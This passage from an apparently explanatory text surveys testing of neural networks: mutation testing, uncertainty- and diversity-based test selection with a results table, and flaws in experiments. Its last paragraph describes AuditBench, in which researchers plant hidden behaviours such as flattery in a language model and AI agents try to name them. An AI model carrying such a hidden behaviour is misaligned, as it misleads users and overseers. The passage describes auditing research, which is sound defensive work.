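Jahangirova and colleagues used the same reasoning for real faults that reduce a network's performance. They ran the faulty and corrected programs 20 times each and required the difference in performance to be statistically significant and more than negligible.

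### How closely do mutants resemble real mistakes?

Early mutants had little in common with the mistakes developers report. Humbatova and colleagues found matching mutations for only six of their 92 types of fault. None of the 92 involved changing the weights of a finished network.

DeepCrime, a later tool, bases its 24 kinds of mutation on real faults and applies them before training. Jahangirova and colleagues found that it could have produced 62 of their 305 faults, or about 20%, counting those that would need several changes. The share was 43% when they left out two of the five collections, which consist almost entirely of faults that the tool isn't designed to imitate.

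Panichella and Liem, of Delft University of Technology, question whether these tools perform mutation testing at all. They compare training to test-driven development, in which programmers write tests first and then revise the program until it passes. In this comparison, the training images and their labels are the tests, the training algorithm is the programmer, and the network is the program. Mislabeling training images therefore changes the tests, whereas mutation testing is supposed to change the program and leave the tests alone.

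Changing the weights of a finished network fits the definition better, because the network is the program. But some mutations of a finished network are unlikely to represent real mistakes, since a training algorithm would never duplicate a layer or replace an activation function.

Panichella and Liem also doubt that the two assumptions behind mutation testing apply to networks. Nobody can say whether a network is nearly correct without a definition of the correct version. A perfect score on the training images would be a bad sign, because it suggests that the network has memorised them. It is also unclear what counts as a small change. Retraining can alter many weights without introducing a fault, and the effect of altering a single neuron depends greatly on which neuron it is.

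Their objection to mislabelled training images is weaker if the tester wants to assess a held-out test set. The test images stay the same, and training on the wrong labels produces a faulty network that the test set should expose. Whatever they call the experiment, the pedestrian detector's developers could usefully check whether their test set would reveal that a tenth of the wheelchair users in the training data were mislabelled.

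The lack of realism is harder to overcome. Mutants with altered weights take little compute to make but don't resemble any mistake in the taxonomy, while more realistic ones require a lot of training. A tester who made one mutant of each of DeepCrime's 24 kinds and trained each one 20 times would have to train 480 networks, which is feasible for a small network that reads digits but not for a large language model.

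### Choosing which images to label

Suppose the detector's developers have 10,000 unlabelled images from the road and can label only 300. They would need a representative sample to estimate accuracy, but they should choose images that the detector is likely to get wrong if they want to find faults.

Many classifiers output a probability for each class, and a simple strategy is to label the images about which the network is least certain. DeepGini, a method from 2020, measures uncertainty with the Gini score. If a network gives m classes the probabilities p₁ to pₘ for an image x, the score is

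ξ(x) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²)

For an image to which the detector gives equal probabilities of "yes" and "no", the score is

1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is

1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18

so the developers would label the first image before the second. A score of 0 means that the network gives one class a probability of 1.

An even simpler method, MaxP, subtracts the highest probability from 1. With two classes, it always ranks images in the same order as the Gini score, but with three or more it may not. For the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), both scores are 0.5. For (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the Gini score rises to 0.56, but MaxP falls to 0.4.

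Both are black-box methods. They work badly when a network makes wrong predictions with high confidence, as Li and colleagues found with swapped training labels. They can also waste labels on near-duplicates, because similar images often get similar scores. If the detector has low confidence on images of wheelchair users at night, nearly all of its 300 lowest-confidence images may show them.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues designed DeepGD to avoid this by looking for images that are both uncertain and varied. For a set of images S, it calculates the average Gini score and a measure called geometric diversity. Let F be a table with one row of VGG-16 features for each image. The diversity is the determinant

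GD(S) = det(F Fᵀ)

For two images with two features each, this is the square of the area of the parallelogram that the two rows span. Images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image instead has the features (0.9, 0.1), it is much more like the first, and the diversity falls to 0.01.

DeepGD starts with 700 random sets of images, each of the required size. Over 300 rounds, it combines parts of good sets and replaces images that add little uncertainty or variety. No set is likely to be best on both measures, so it finally chooses the set that comes closest to the highest value reached on each.

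The researchers compared DeepGD with other methods on six pairs of networks and image collections, and counted faults by clustering. If F_S is the set of faults that the chosen images reveal and F the set of all known faults, the fault detection rate is

FDR(S) = |F_S| / min(|S|, |F|)

The denominator is the largest number of faults the chosen images could reveal. For the digit reader with 85 faults, 100 images that reveal 34 of them have a rate of 34/85, or 40%. The table gives the rates for 300 images. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes, and SVHN contains pictures of house numbers.

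| Images and network | Random | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Surprise, based on distance | MaxP | Gini | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 22% | 28% | 37% | 54% | 53% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 19% | 17% | 45% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| MNIST, LeNet1 | 25% | 25% | 40% | 53% | 44% | 54% |
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 24% | 33% | 52% | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet4 | 17% | 25% | 45% | 51% | 47% | 53% |
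| SVHN, LeNet5 | 17% | 13% | 36% | 58% | 61% | 62% |

Neuron coverage averaged 23.5%, little better than the 20.7% for random choice. Surprise, another white-box measure, averaged 42.5%. DeepGD came first in every row, but its average of 58.2% was only 2.3 points above that of MaxP, which takes one subtraction per image.

The researchers recommend DeepGD because the second-best method varied between networks, so a tester who picked another method might end up with the worst black-box method. DeepGD took between 200 and 850 seconds to choose the images, compared with about five for the Gini score or MaxP, but labelling the images would cost far more than the extra computing.

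The way the researchers counted faults also favored DeepGD. It selects images with varied VGG-16 features, and the researchers defined faults by clustering misclassified images on the same features, so DeepGD is likely to reach many clusters even if they don't correspond to separate defects. Aghababaeyan and colleagues reply that the clusters of misclassified images are very different from those in the whole test set, but this only partly answers the objection. DeepGD's small lead over MaxP might disappear if faults were counted differently. The uncertainty methods' much larger lead over neuron coverage is more reliable, because MaxP and the Gini score don't use these features.

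### Flaws in the experiments

The networks in these comparisons often make many mistakes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deliberately trained some of theirs slightly badly to leave room for improvement, and their two digit readers were 84.5% and 87.85% accurate. By contrast, the digit reader in *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) was right on 99.26% of its test images, which would leave only 74 failures in 10,000. Poorly trained networks provide enough failures to compare methods, but a method that works on them may not work on a good network.

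Ghamizi and colleagues list this among ten hazards that can make a testing method look better than it is. None of the 30 papers they examined used the best networks available when it was published. To measure the effect of such hazards, they tested several selection scores on six classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Five of the classifiers were trained to resist adversarial examples. They randomly divided 1,000 photographs into 40 groups and checked whether groups with higher scores had lower accuracy.

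The published correlations between the Gini score and accuracy are positive, ranging from 0.14 to 0.75 depending on the classifier. This would mean that the score was higher for groups the network classified more accurately. The score is meant to do the opposite, so the positive sign may be an error. On photographs with blur and other distortions, the correlation stayed between −0.18 and 0.18. Distance-based surprise was the best score on ordinary photographs, with correlations between −0.79 and −0.93 for all six classifiers.

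This ranking conflicts with the DeepGD experiment, in which choosing inputs by Gini score found more faults than choosing them by surprise in all six comparisons. The experiments measured different things, since Ghamizi and colleagues scored random groups of 25 photographs and counted every wrong output separately, and they also used much stronger networks. Uncertainty is therefore a sensible first choice for a tester, but the evidence doesn't establish that it beats every white-box measure.

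Results also depend on a method's settings. For one classifier on distorted photographs, the correlation between neuron coverage and accuracy was −0.65 with a threshold of 0.25 and +0.43 with one of 0.75. A researcher who tried several thresholds and reported only the best would mislead readers about how well neuron coverage works.

Many researchers judge a testing method by whether retraining on the images it finds improves the network. Nine of the 30 papers did this, and only two of those checked whether extra training on the original images would have worked as well. When Ghamizi and colleagues ran this check, one classifier's accuracy rose from 87.0% to 93.5% with continued training on the original data. It reached only 88.6% when they replaced half of that data with a selection based on the Gini score. No selection method gave the best accuracy on ordinary photographs for any of the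 six classifiers.

In seven of the nine papers, researchers also evaluated the retrained network on the same images they had used to make its new training data. This is a form of data leakage, because the network has already learned from versions of the test images. With neuron coverage as the selection method, one retrained classifier's measured accuracy was 95.2% with leakage and 88.0% without it.

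Testing a repaired network only with weak attacks can make it look safer than it is. One classifier, after retraining that combined adversarial examples with neuron coverage, was right on 67.9% of photographs altered by a simple attack but only 23.8% of those altered by a stronger one.

### Counting faults in language models

These comparisons all concern small image classifiers, and DeepGD's developers count faults in a way that works only for images. Counting is harder for language models, because two wrong answers may look unrelated and still have the same cause. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a fuzzer, they counted the texts that caused errors, so the additional errors it found may not have had new causes.

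Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*. Each version of their model resembles a mutant made by changing the training data. An investigation succeeded only if the AI agent named the behaviour, so an agent that found a hundred flattering replies still failed unless it identified flattery as their common cause. By this measure, the best black-box tool beat every white-box tool. But as with other mutants, nobody knows how closely planted behaviours resemble the faults that arise in ordinary training.
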